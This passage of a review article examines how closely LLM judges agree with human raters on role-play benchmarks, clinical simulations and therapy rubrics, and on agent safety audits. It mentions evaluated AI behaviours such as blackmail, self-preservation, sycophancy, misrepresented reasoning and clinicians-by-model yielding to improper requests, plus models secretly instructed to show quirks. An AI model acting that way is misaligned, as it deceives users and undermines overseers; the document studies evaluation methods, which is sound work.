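| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge gained | 0 to 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secrets kept | −10 to 0 | 0.95 | 0.22 | none |

The kappa is Randolph's version, which treats every category as equally likely by chance, as PABAK does. Zhou and colleagues merged the 11 possible scores into five bins before calculating it, so chance agreement is 20 per cent. Their overall kappa of 0.503 therefore means that two workers chose the same bin about 60 per cent of the time. They agreed 96 per cent of the time on secrets but only 33 per cent of the time on relationships.

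The workers agreed most on secrets and social rules, where GPT-4's scores correlated poorly with theirs, and least on relationships, where the correlation was fairly good. This mismatch comes partly from the statistics. This kappa can count a small difference between two scores as a full disagreement, which a correlation doesn't. If both workers give 0 to nearly every character, their kappa is high, but the scores have almost no variation for a correlation to measure.

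When GPT-4 and the workers differed, GPT-4 tended to give the higher score. The gap was widest for believability. Workers gave characters played by Llama-2 an average of 4.3 out of 10, and GPT-4 gave them 8.1. For characters played by GPT-4, the workers' average was 7.6 and GPT-4's was 9.3. Only GPT-4's averages include episodes with MPT, the weakest model. Including them should, if anything, have lowered those averages, because a weak partner tended to lower the other player's scores. GPT-4 and the workers still ranked the three models in the same order.

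### Why goal completion did well and secrets did badly

One explanation is that graders can often read the outcome directly from the transcript, such as when a buyer who wanted to pay $80 settles on $85. *SocialGym* (2026) offers some support for this, using games with known results. An LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scored every player in 4,588 game transcripts on the same seven criteria. In the competitive games, the player with the higher payoff also received the higher average score in 92.5 per cent of 15,501 pairs, with ties counting as half. This fell to 81.0 per cent when the researchers left goal completion out of the average. Because the transcripts included the game results, this is good evidence that a judge can use an outcome it is shown. It is much weaker evidence about criteria that require inference, and the study included no human raters.

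But a leaked secret also appears in the transcript. In one *SOTOPIA* episode, a model playing a police officer volunteered early on that she had covered up her brother's crime. If observable evidence were enough for LLM judges and human raters to agree, the secrets criterion should have been one of the easier ones, but it had the lowest correlation.

Rare violations explain more of that result. Workers' average scores for secrets were between −0.18 and −0.37 for the three models, on a scale that goes down to −10. Nearly every character must have scored at or close to 0, so the correlation depends on a few leaks, the same problem that rare behaviours cause with yes/no flags.

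Rarity doesn't fully explain GPT-4's disagreement with the workers, though. On social rules, GPT-4's average penalties were between −0.07 and −0.11, while the workers' were five to seven times as large, between −0.36 and −0.67. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4's scores with the range between the lowest and highest human score for the same character. GPT-4's scores were usually inside or close to that range on five criteria, but often well above it on secrets and social rules.

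Believability has a different problem, because GPT-4 placed most characters near the top of the scale. A narrow spread of scores lowers a correlation even if the judge's errors are no bigger. Suppose a judge correlates with people at $r$ on one set of transcripts, and a second set has only a fraction $u$ of the spread in human scores. If the judge's errors stay the same size, the new correlation is

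$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

If the scores had half the spread, the correlation of 0.71 for goal completion would fall to 0.45, the same as for believability. Spread alone could therefore explain the difference between the two criteria, but it probably doesn't, because GPT-4's average score for Llama-2 was almost four points too high.

None of these explanations fits the relationship criterion very well. It is interpretive and the workers often chose different bins, yet the correlation was 0.56, and GPT-4's averages for the three models were within 0.1 of the workers'. Graders can apparently agree on an interpretive criterion if their scores tend in the same direction on average.

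The differences between criteria matter when reporting a single score. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) uses goal completion as its main measure but also reports the plain average of the seven raw scores, as Zhou and colleagues did. In the crowd workers' scores, GPT-4 beat Llama-2 by 1.33 points on that average. Goal completion and believability account for 68 per cent of the gap, while secrets and social rules together account for only about 4 per cent, so a judge that ignored every leaked secret and broken rule would barely change the gap.

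### Roles played by models and by people

Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 is better at scoring models than at scoring people, because the correlations dropped on every criterion except goal completion when humans played the roles. Their table shows a second exception, social rules, where the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.42. It gives no correlation for secrets when humans played, probably because GPT-4 gave every human player a 0.

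The conclusion is also less certain than it looks, because the 42 episodes with human players contain at most 84 human-played characters. Under the usual test for a difference between two correlations, only the fall on finances, from 0.62 to 0.34, is clearly larger than chance would produce. The falls on relationships, believability and knowledge could be noise, as could the rise on social rules.

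Any real drop could be due to harder tasks, since people played only the 20 that the researchers had picked as hardest for GPT-4, while the model-played episodes came from the full set. It could also be due to style. People wrote about 17 words per turn and GPT-4 about 45, and shorter turns may leave a judge more to infer.

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*. They used a training exercise in which a customer negotiates a software contract with a supplier who wants to raise the price. At each of 23 turns, the supplier had two possible replies, one from the training company's script and one from a version of Llama 3 trained on similar exercises. Both replies followed the same conversation, so the situations were equally hard for both. Thirty-eight participants each rated the replies for about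 half of the turns on six criteria, and several LLM judges did the same.

Overall-quality scores from the best judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, correlated with human ratings at 0.63 for the scripted replies and −0.001 for the LLM-written ones, the opposite of the pattern in *SOTOPIA*. A smaller judge, Mistral-7B, agreed slightly more with people on the LLM-written replies (0.33 against 0.20), so the direction of the gap seems to depend on the judge too. With 23 replies of each kind, the Gemini gap is probably real, but the Mistral gap may be due to chance. The human replies were also polished scripts, whereas people improvised in *SOTOPIA*.

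The researchers then put rated replies from the same conversation into Gemini's prompt as examples. Six randomly chosen examples raised the correlation for LLM-written replies from about zero to 0.66, while for scripted replies it slipped to 0.52. The gap had gone, or reversed. The effect differed by criterion, as the correlations for both kinds of reply together show:

| Criterion | No examples | Six random examples |
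|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Maintains context | −0.28 | 0.23 |
| Interesting | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Uses knowledge | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Overall quality | 0.52 | 0.66 |

No correlation can be computed for the sixth criterion, whether the reply was understandable, because Gemini gave every reply the top score. People's scores were nearly all high too, so Gemini agreed with them almost every time, but the correlation can't show this.

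The judge did worse on "uses knowledge" when given examples, even though this is arguably the easiest criterion to check, because a grader can compare the reply with the background facts. Lu and colleagues recommend the six-example prompt, which is reasonable if overall quality is the target. But they chose it as the best of several prompts on the same 23 turns they used to measure its accuracy, and the examples came from the same negotiation, so the 0.66 would probably be lower on a new scenario. They also used the judge on three other scenarios, without human ratings to check it against.

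### A pooled figure of 0.825

*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated characters an emotional state that carries over from one conversation to the next. Twenty-five of these characters spent 12 simulated hours in a small virtual world, and LLM judges scored their conversations on six criteria adapted in part from Zhou and colleagues. Linguists at three institutions scored a subset of the conversations with the same rubric.

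The headline result is a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.825 between people and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this figure treats the judge and three linguists as one group of four raters. Half of the six pairs in that group are pairs of linguists, whose agreement with each other raises the alpha. The average correlation between the judge and the linguists was 0.805, compared with 0.940 between linguists, so the judge agreed with the linguists noticeably less than they agreed with each other.

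Pooling the criteria probably raised the figure too. If every grader gives about 9 for communication and about 5 for empathy, their pooled scores will agree strongly even if they can't tell which conversation was more empathetic. Taken separately, the two criteria with the strongest agreement reached 0.732 for believability and 0.626 for emotional appropriateness, both well below the pooled 0.825. Among the linguists alone, they reached 0.806 and 0.774. If the lower figures also cover all four graders, alpha between the judge and a single linguist would be roughly 0.66 for believability and 0.48 for appropriateness.

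The linguists agreed most on emotional continuity (0.871) and least on empathy (0.575). The empathy rubric lists what to look for and what not to reward, such as generic sympathy, flattery or claims about feelings that the text doesn't support. It also suggests a neutral 5 when a conversation has no emotional content. But people using it still had to decide whether a reply showed real understanding of the situation or only repeated the usual phrases.

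Scores on two other criteria varied little. The judge scored communication so close to the maximum that its agreement with the linguists suffered. The subset contained almost no violations of social rules, so Fu and colleagues rightly left out that coefficient as uninformative, and nobody knows whether the judge would catch a violation. Their rubric for social rules is one of the most explicit in this group of studies and lists things that do not count as violations, but the comparison can't show whether that helped.

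### Counting unhelpful behaviour in simulated meetings

A grader can mark each turn where a particular behaviour occurs instead of scoring the whole conversation. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) did this for ten behaviours common in real talk, such as interrupting or dodging a question. They gave a model the first part of a real meeting or debate and had it write the next 30 turns for all the speakers. Five doctoral students marked 1,080 turns from 36 conversations, some real and some continued by GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's o4-mini marked the same turns using the same instructions.

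The researchers measured agreement between people by comparing each student's count for a conversation with the average of the other four students' counts. They measured the judge's agreement in a similar way, which avoids most of the unfairness of comparing the judge with an average but each student with other individual students.

| Behaviour | Correlation between people | Correlation of judge with people | Turns marked by people (average) | Turns marked by judge |
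|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 0.73 | 0.67 | 33.4 | 12 |
| Off topic | 0.42 | 0.48 | 11.6 | 15 |
| Repetition | 0.37 | 0.61 | 18.4 | 23 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.36 | 0.32 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Under-answering | 0.36 | 0.66 | 16.8 | 38 |
| Factual inaccuracy | 0.26 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Unclear intent | 0.21 | 0.67 | 9.8 | 42 |
| Logical contradiction | 0.21 | 0.04 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Redundant information | 0.20 | 0.19 | 10.4 | 12 |
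| Misunderstanding | 0.00 | 0.21 | 4.6 | 6 |

People agreed best on interruptions, which usually leave a visible sign, such as an unfinished sentence. The judge agreed with them almost as well about which conversations had more interruptions, but it found only about a third as many as people did. On unclear intent, the judge seems to do much better than people, 0.67 to 0.21, but it marked more than four times as many turns as they did.

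These correlations are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. They use the number of marked turns per conversation, so two graders' counts can correlate perfectly even if they never mark the same turn. The sample also mixes real conversations with GPT-4.1 continuations, which by o4-mini's count contain almost none of these behaviours, so a grader who could only tell real from simulated would still get a positive correlation. With 36 conversations, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from near zero to about 0.6.

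The choice of judge greatly affected the scores, even with the same rubric. GPT-5.1, set to its higher reasoning level, marked no interruptions and 72 repetitions. Claude Opus 4 marked 32 turns for persistent disagreement, against the students' average of 4.4, although its correlation with them was 0.59, higher than o4-mini's. Kamoi and colleagues chose o4-mini because it agreed best overall with these students, so its figures probably slightly overstate how well it agrees with human raters.

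The researchers also had the judge and human raters give 54 conversations overall scores from 1 to 10. The judge's correlation with people was 0.55 for consistency and 0.59 for collaborativeness, compared with 0.52 and 0.44 between people. By this standard, the overall scores are at least as trustworthy as the turn-by-turn counts. But they did not reflect an obvious problem with GPT-4.1 after the researchers trained it on real meetings. Its overall scores were almost the same as those of real conversations (5.3 and 5.7, compared with 5.2 and 5.7), although in the turn-by-turn marking it repeated itself about five times as often, with characters agreeing with each other over and over.

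### Other benchmarks from 2026

*SocialArena* (2026) reports the lowest agreement, but its judges chose one of four preference labels instead of giving rubric scores. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max matched the expert label 43 to 45 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for a person working alone and 25 per cent for guessing. The judges' reasons matched the experts' in only 16 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for a person. So the use of an old model does not fully explain the weak results of 2023. The four judges come from different companies but matched the expert label at nearly the same rate, which suggests that they share a difficulty with the task. However, labels that are hard to apply from written instructions would produce the same pattern.

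*EvolvingWorld* (2026), which simulates characters from literature over many scenes, found closer agreement. Three people compared pairs of models on 60 simulations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the same winner as the majority especially often when scores were averaged over all criteria. Averaging cancels some errors on individual criteria, so this is the easiest test for a judge to pass. The annotators needed about an hour per sample, which helps explain why human checks of long role-plays cover few samples.

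Two studies outside role-play offer evidence on whether LLM judges struggle with the same criteria as human raters. In *SocialPersona* (2026), a test of personalised replies, three annotators had an alpha of 0.79 for fluency and 0.65 for coverage, the most subjective criterion, and both LLM judges also did worst on coverage. In *T1-Bench*, annotators agreed slightly better on the coherence of an agent's conversation than on its helpfulness (0.69 and 0.66), but the judge's correlation with them was lower for coherence (0.46) than for helpfulness (0.53). The samples were only 30 replies and 60 conversations, respectively, so each pattern is weak evidence on its own.

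### What a single comparison cannot separate

All of these studies compare graders once, with a fixed rubric, and then look at which criteria had high agreement, so they can't isolate the effect of a clear rubric. Goal completion and secrets differ in how precisely the rubric defines them, but also in how much their scores vary and in what the grader has to work out. Goal completion scored 0.71 and secrets 0.22, but we can't tell from this how much of the gap better wording would close.

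Comparing across studies is also hard. Agreement on believability had a kappa of 0.20 among Zhou and colleagues' crowd workers and an alpha of 0.81 among Fu and colleagues' linguists. Fu and colleagues' rubric describes each band of scores and asks more specific questions, such as whether the conversation feels scripted. But their raters also had more relevant training, the conversations came from different systems, and the two statistics treat small differences between scores differently. Any of these could account for most of the improvement.

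The effect of a rubric's wording can be tested by changing it while keeping the transcripts and graders the same. Zhou and colleagues tried a small version of this by giving GPT-4 a description of each band of scores. For example, −5 to −3 on relationships meant a significant decline with growing conflict or detachment. The descriptions didn't improve agreement with people. The correlation stayed at 0.71 for goal completion, barely changed for relationships and knowledge, and fell from 0.45 to 0.35 for believability. For social rules it went from 0.33 to −0.59, probably more because there were so few violations than because of the wording. The human scores still came from the original instructions, so the experiment tested whether a fuller prompt would bring GPT-4 closer to people who had worked without it. It did not test whether the two would agree more if both used the fuller version.

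## Comparisons on simulated clinical conversations

Medical schools scored role-play long before LLMs existed. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a student interviews a standardized patient, an actor trained to play someone with a particular illness, and trained graders score the encounter with a checklist or rating scale. Researchers have also scored role-play by working clinicians. In *Effects of a 105 hours psychological training program*, a cancer care trial, nine trained psychologists coded each utterance in transcribed 20-minute interviews by form, function and psychological depth, without knowing who had taken the training.

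Medicine is a good place to test LLM judges because many of the rubrics already exist and licensed professionals can apply them, as they did for the VERA-MH suicide-risk test. The criteria also range from concrete actions, such as whether a doctor ordered a scan, to more subjective qualities, such as whether a therapist understood the patient. LLM judges have generally agreed with human raters more on the concrete actions, but the choice of transcripts has affected agreement almost as much as the type of criterion.

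### Whether the doctor gave in

In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model playing a doctor would agree to something that clinical guidelines advise against: a CT scan for a migraine-type headache, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or opioids for back pain caused by lifting. Another model played the patient and kept pressing for ten exchanges. Nineteen doctor models produced 1,425 conversations. Three LLM judges assigned each conversation to one of four categories, and the majority label counted. Two physicians labelled 95 of the conversations without seeing the judges' labels, and the paper does not describe tuning the judges to match the physicians.

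On the main question, whether the doctor agreed to the request, kappa was 0.936 between the two physicians, and 0.957 and 0.936 between the judge panel and each of them. With 95 conversations, that means the physicians disagreed with each other on three, and the panel disagreed with one physician on two and with the other on three. Conditions were close to ideal for agreement because the answer was yes or no, the transcript showed whether the doctor ordered the scan, and the doctor gave in nearly half the time, so neither answer was rare.

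The panel was worse at telling one kind of refusal from another. The physicians labelled 5.3 and 10.5 per cent of conversations as avoidance, meaning that the doctor neither addressed the request directly nor gave clear guidance, while the panel labelled none that way. The panel labelled 55.8 per cent as appropriate refusals, compared with 49.5 and 44.2 per cent for the physicians. Kappa for appropriate refusal was still 0.874 and 0.771, but the reported tests imply that every disagreement was a conversation that the panel labelled an appropriate refusal and the physician did not. There were six of these with the first physician and 11 with the second. Ranking models by this measure would therefore overrate those that avoid the request.

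The rubric required the judges to choose avoidance over either kind of refusal when more than one label could apply. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the avoidance label for 7.4 per cent of conversations, a rate between those of the two physicians. GPT-4o mini and Grok-4 Fast never used it, so they outvoted Gemini every time. Majority voting, which is meant to remove one model's quirks, therefore removed a category that both physicians considered necessary.

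### Checklist items in student examinations

OSCE checklists contain many questions that are almost as concrete. In *Large Language Models for Medical OSCE Assessment*, Shakur, Holcomb and colleagues (2024) tested LLMs on a single item, whether the student summarised the patient's medical history, using 2,027 recorded encounters from a Texas medical school. The school's trained graders had scored the videos, while the LLMs read automatic transcripts. GPT-4's kappa with the graders was 0.42 for the 2019 examinations, 0.56 for 2020, 0.87 for 2021 and 0.88 for 2022.

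The judge was the same in all four years, and agreement rose for the other leading models too. The share of students who got full credit can't explain the jump in agreement after 2020, because it was almost the same in 2020 and 2021 (70.2 and 70.1 per cent). Clearer recordings might have helped, but the models agreed with each other about equally often every year. Shakur and colleagues conclude that the human grading most likely changed. A school validating GPT-4 would have rejected it based on the 2019 examinations but been impressed by its results on the 2022 ones.

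In *Transcript-based large language model scoring as a low-cost second rater*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts rescore the items on which two graders disagreed, because disagreement alone doesn't show which grader is wrong. An examiner in the room and a DeepSeek model using a rubric fixed beforehand had each scored 8,405 checklist items from 240 student interviews. They agreed on 89.5 per cent of the items. Three experts rescored the other 882 without seeing either score, and at least two of them agreed on 818. The model's score matched the experts' majority score on 65.5 per cent of those 818 items, and the examiner's matched it on 27.9 per cent.

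The examiners were mostly too generous. Where the experts gave zero, the examiners also gave zero in only 26.1 per cent of cases, compared with 69.3 per cent for the model.

The gap between the model and the examiner is much smaller over the whole examination. The experts also checked 752 items on which the two had agreed, and confirmed 99.1 per cent of those scores. If that rate holds for all such items, the model matched the experts on about 96 per cent of items overall and the examiner on about 92 per cent. Even so, correcting the errors moved 29.2 per cent of the examiner's grades and 19.2 per cent of the model's into a different band.

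Sending only disputed items to experts is sensible because it cuts their work by about 90 per cent and leaves them the items most likely to be wrong. It can't catch errors that both graders make, but the audit suggests these were uncommon. The experts' verdicts are a weaker part of the method, because they agreed only moderately with each other on the disputed items (kappa 0.45) and based their reference on the transcript. An examiner who gave credit for something visible in the room could have been right. Feng and colleagues therefore say that deciding whether the model can replace a second person requires a reference that doesn't depend on the transcript. *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* removes one source of mismatch by giving two educators the same text-only transcripts as the models, but neither group could then score tone or body language.

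### Items that depend on the whole conversation

Brace, Furman and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI-generated assessment compare to expert assessment in simulation-based experiences*, compared AI and expert scores item by item. They used SimConverse, a commercial program, to simulate a woman with excess weight and score each conversation on 11 yes/no items about whether the student discussed her weight sensitively. Researchers and volunteers recorded 31 practice conversations, which one expert also scored. The team rewrote the instructions for the weakest items, tried ten more conversations and revised again. The same expert then scored 30 new conversations by medical students, none of which had been used to tune the judge.

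Seven items began and ended with a Gwet's AC1 of about 0.8 or higher. The other four were less stable.

| Item | AC1, first round | AC1, student conversations | Credit given by expert | Credit given by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked if weight loss was a priority | 0.56 | 0.84 | 24% | 27% |
| Acknowledged how complex managing weight is | 0.50 | 0.66 | 41% | 47% |
| Offered support and partnership | 0.50 | 0.64 | 57% | 77% |
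| Accepted the patient's preference about discussing weight | 0.83 | 0.49 | 50% | 67% |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.89 and 0.42 as the final values for the items in the top and bottom rows. The values here come from its detailed results and fit the percentages reported there.)

The largest gain was on the item that a grader can score by finding one question in the transcript. The other three items depend on the whole conversation, and the judge still graded them all more leniently than the expert did. For example, it initially gave credit for any general remark that changing habits is hard, while the expert wanted the student to mention specific reasons why managing weight is complicated.

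The new wording may not explain all of the improvement, because after the first round the team also reprogrammed the patient to be more reluctant to talk about her weight. That probably gave students more chances to ignore her wishes, which may be why agreement fell on the last item even after the team had narrowed its wording. The samples were also small, and the 95 per cent interval for the weight-loss item in the first round ran from 0.24 to 0.88.

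### When partial credit is an option

In *Using LLMs to Grade Clinical Reasoning for Medical Students*, Schiött, Ivegren and colleagues (2025) had LLMs grade 30 interviews between Swedish medical students and a robot playing a rheumatology patient. The graders answered 701 questions in total, such as whether the student had asked about morning stiffness. The possible answers were yes, no, partially, and not applicable, which was used when the patient had volunteered the information. Four rheumatologists worked in pairs, and each pair graded 15 interviews. Both members of a pair gave the same answer 65 per cent of the time, and a senior physician from the other pair settled disagreements. The researchers did not tune the models on these interviews, but they did pick the best of seven, o3-mini. It had a pooled kappa of 0.68 with the settled answers, compared with 0.71 for the physicians.

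The 0.71 is partly a result of how the physicians settled disagreements. When a pair agreed, their answer counted as correct. When they disagreed, the third physician usually sided with one of them, which made that one right and the other wrong. Two graders who agree on 65 per cent of questions will therefore be right on average 65 + 35/2 = 82.5 per cent of the time, whatever their skill, which is the accuracy the study reports for its physicians. An outside rheumatologist would not have had this advantage, so o3-mini may compare better with people than the two kappas suggest. Schiött and colleagues recommend testing this with a separate group of experts.

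However, the model was clearly weak on "partially". It gave the settled answer 90.6 per cent of the time when that answer was yes and 84.2 per cent when it was no, but only 19.8 per cent when it was "partially". The physicians reached 61.3 per cent on "partially". Only 53 of the 701 settled answers were "partially", so failing on most of them barely affected the model's kappa. Like "avoidance" in *SycoEval-EM*, the label covers cases between two clear outcomes, and the judge tended to assign them to one of those outcomes instead.

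Adding up many items can hide such errors completely. In *AI- Versus Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* (Takahashi, Shikino and colleagues, 2025), five clinical instructors and two ChatGPT models scored seven interviews with an AI patient on a 25-item scale. The models' total scores correlated with the instructors' average at 0.90. But the reliability of a single instructor was only 0.38, so even a perfect judge's scores would be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.87. The extra 0.03 is almost certainly luck, because with only seven interviews, a correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.46 to 0.99.

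### Choosing the better of two explanations

*DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulates the conversation a patient has before going home from hospital. One model explains the diagnosis, medication and follow-up to another model, which plays a patient with a set level of education, health literacy and anxiety. For 49 cases, a nurse and a physician each chose the better of two versions of the conversation on language, human-centred communication, coverage, teaching strategy and overall quality.

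Kappa was 0.715 between the two experts and 0.591 between the experts and the judge, DeepSeek-V3. The two experts agreed on 42 of 49 cases (85.7 per cent), and the judge agreed with the experts on 39 (79.6 per cent). A difference of three cases could easily be chance, so the study doesn't establish that the judge was worse than a second expert. Yao and colleagues don't describe tuning the judge on these cases.

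The study leaves open whether the judge's scores are at the right level. The experts stated preferences, while the judge gave ratings, which the researchers converted for the comparison. Yet the benchmark reports the judge's scores themselves for 18 models, and nobody has checked those against human scores.

### Therapy skills

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, an established psychotherapy rubric, scores 11 skills in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) from 0 to 6. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 116 simulated ten-turn sessions in which seven models played the therapist. Two CBT-trained practitioners, both coauthors of the paper, rated the sessions without knowing which model they were rating. Both rated a fifth of the sessions, and each remaining session had only one rater.

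The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with short examples of each skill in its prompt, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' scores. The paper compares this with 0.59, the reliability that a 1986 study found for people rating human therapists. The practitioners' agreement with each other would be a better comparison, because the 0.56 and 0.59 are different statistics from very different sessions.

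| Skill | Two practitioners | Judge and practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Feedback | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Pacing | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Homework | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Focus on key thoughts or behaviours | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Agenda | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Strategy for change | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Understanding | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.56 |

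On average, the judge agreed with the practitioners almost as much as they agreed with each other. The results for individual skills don't follow the usual pattern, in which concrete criteria are easier. The judge did worst on whether the therapist set an agenda, which is one of the easier things to see in a transcript. On understanding and warmth, which take more inference, it agreed with the practitioners slightly more than they agreed with each other. The agenda result may be particular to Claude, because o3-mini reached 0.58 on that skill with the rubric alone. The human figures come from only about 23 sessions, so any one row could be quite inaccurate.

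The 0.56 average is probably a little too high. Huang and colleagues compared six model and prompt combinations, with averages from 0.43 to 0.56, and chose the best one using the same sessions on which they reported its accuracy. The average also leaves out guided discovery and the use of CBT techniques, which they dropped because the practitioners agreed least on them.

The judge also flagged four kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as failing to respond to a crisis. It caught about 90 per cent of the cases the practitioners flagged. But its F1 score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, was only 0.55, which implies more than half of its flags were false alarms. That would be acceptable if a clinician reviewed each flag, but not if a developer reported the flag rate as the rate of unsafe behaviour.

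### Transcripts written to differ in skill

The highest agreement on therapy skills comes from *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* (2026), whose transcripts differed by design. GPT-4.1-mini played a student therapist, prompted to act as a novice, an intermediate or an expert. Three physicians and 13 people recruited on the research platform Prolific scored ten sessions of CBT and ten of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had an ICC with the raters' average of 0.959 for motivational interviewing and 0.934 for CBT. The study reports no tuning of the judge on these ratings.

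The judge compared well with individual raters. When the researchers compared each human rater with the average of the other 15, the median ICC was 0.944 for motivational interviewing and 0.877 for CBT. But most of the raters weren't clinicians, so these figures mainly measure agreement with lay readers of the rubric.

The bigger problem is that the task was easy. The novice prompt called for a directive style, little reflection and premature advice, while the expert prompt called for reflective listening and support for the patient's autonomy. The rubric scores these same behaviors. The judge's average scores for the three levels of motivational interviewing were 1.18, 1.75 and 3.57 on a five-point scale.

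Correlations and ICCs rise when the scores are more spread out, even if the graders' errors stay the same size. Writing some transcripts to be bad and others to be good therefore raises agreement without making either grader more accurate.

The judge's scores for motivational interviewing varied about a third as much within a single skill level as across all three, and the judge's correlation with the human average was 0.97. If the ten sessions covered the three levels evenly and the judge's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would be about 0.8 within a typical level and about 0.4 among the novice sessions, which were nearly all alike. These are rough estimates from the published figures, because the 0.97 pools nine criteria, but an instructor grading one class of trainees is much closer to the single-level case.

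*TherapyGym* has a milder version of the same problem, since its therapists ranged from small open models to some of the strongest available in early 2025. Both studies also tested their judges on 133 real counselling sessions already labelled as high quality (110) or low quality (23). In the motivational-interviewing study, the judge classified 91.7 per cent of them correctly. Labelling every session high quality would have scored 82.7 per cent, so the more useful result is that the judge identified 18 of the 23 low-quality sessions. The labels came from information about the source videos, not from trained raters scoring the transcripts, and they don't show how well a judge separates an adequate session from a good one.

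### The right ranking at the wrong level

Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, compared single replies instead of whole simulated conversations. They took moments from real German-language therapy sessions and had GPT-5.2 write an alternative to the therapist's reply. Ten licensed therapists or psychiatrists and one psychology student rated ten pairs of replies on scales from 1 to 7, without knowing which replies were the therapist's. OpenAI's o3-mini rated the same pairs, and the paper describes no tuning of the model to the experts' ratings.

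| Replies | Experts' overall score | Judge's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.30 | 6.65 |
| Human therapist | 3.52 | 4.47 |

Both the judge and the experts put GPT-5.2 well ahead, and their scores on the four rated dimensions had correlations of 0.72 to 0.86. Some of that correlation comes from the gap between the two sources, because a judge that could only recognise GPT-5.2's replies and score them higher would still have correlated with the experts to some extent.

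The judge scored both GPT-5.2 and the therapists higher than the experts did, by 1.35 and 0.95 points respectively, which widened the gap between them from 1.78 points to 2.18. On whether a reply contained anything counterproductive, the judge gave all ten GPT-5.2 replies the maximum of 7, while the experts' average was 5.10. Subtracting a constant from the judge's scores would not fix this, because identical scores can't show which replies the experts had doubts about.

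Agreement on the ranking may also reflect a shared bias toward longer replies. Across the full set of sessions, GPT-5.2's replies averaged 84 words and the therapists' 30. Therapists often keep their replies short on purpose, and a short reply that works in a session can seem inadequate in a transcript. Kamber and colleagues acknowledge that length may have influenced the ratings, which would have raised agreement if it influenced the experts and the judge in the same way.

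## Comparisons on agent task runs and safety audits

An agent that uses tools leaves a record of its actions as well as its text. A grader can see that it opened a file, sent an email or skipped a step, which should take less interpretation than rating a therapist's warmth. LLM judges and human raters tend to agree on whether an agent took a specific action. They disagree more about half-finished work and behaviour that barely counts as harmful.

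### Scoring a safety audit

Anthropic's tool Bloom starts from a researcher's description of a behaviour, sometimes with example transcripts, and runs in four stages. In the understanding stage, a model works out what the behaviour looks like and why it matters. In the ideation stage, it writes scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out. In the rollout stage, it acts these out with the target agent. In the judgment stage, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and scores of 7 or more count towards the headline figure.

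After settling the judge's instructions, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score them (12 according to their appendix). The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, including blackmail, self-promotion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most strongly with the human labels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75.

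A rank correlation can hide errors at the threshold, so the researchers also grouped the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The high group starts at Bloom's threshold, which makes this comparison more relevant to the headline figure than the 0.86 correlation. Opus 4.1 and the human labels matched most consistently in the low and high groups, and less consistently in the medium group, just below the threshold. In a few cases one score was low and the other high. The researchers found no systematic cause, but some of those transcripts were very technical, and others showed borderline behaviour that people could reasonably interpret differently.

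The check used only 40 transcripts for 12 behaviours, or three or four per behaviour, which is too few to show whether Opus 4.1 recognises blackmail better than sycophancy, for example. With a sample this small, a correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.93. Opus 4.1 was also the best of 11 candidates, and selecting it on that basis may have inflated its correlation. The researchers chose transcripts from across the range of scores, which also raises a correlation, as it did for the therapy sessions written to differ in skill.

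The labels are also not very independent, because Bloom's developers wrote them. They don't report how well human labellers agreed with each other. They had already refined the judge's instructions using errors made by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they acknowledge that this probably helped those two models score highest. The 0.86 is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.1 can tell mild cases from severe ones as Bloom's developers intended, but much weaker evidence that a reported rate for any one behaviour is right.

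When each judge scored the same transcripts repeatedly, GPT-5's scores varied much more than the Claude models'. They varied most for self-preservation and for reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. They also varied more when GPT-5 judged without extended reasoning, and more on transcripts with higher average scores, which are the most likely to count towards the headline figure.

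### Models altered to misbehave

Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom without human labels, using models whose behaviour they had deliberately changed. They gave Claude models secret instructions to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery, defending the moral worth of objects or growing more cheerful as a conversation went on. For each quirk, Bloom produced three sets of 50 transcripts with the altered model and three with the same model unaltered. If the scores are valid, the altered model should score at least 7 much more often than the unaltered one.

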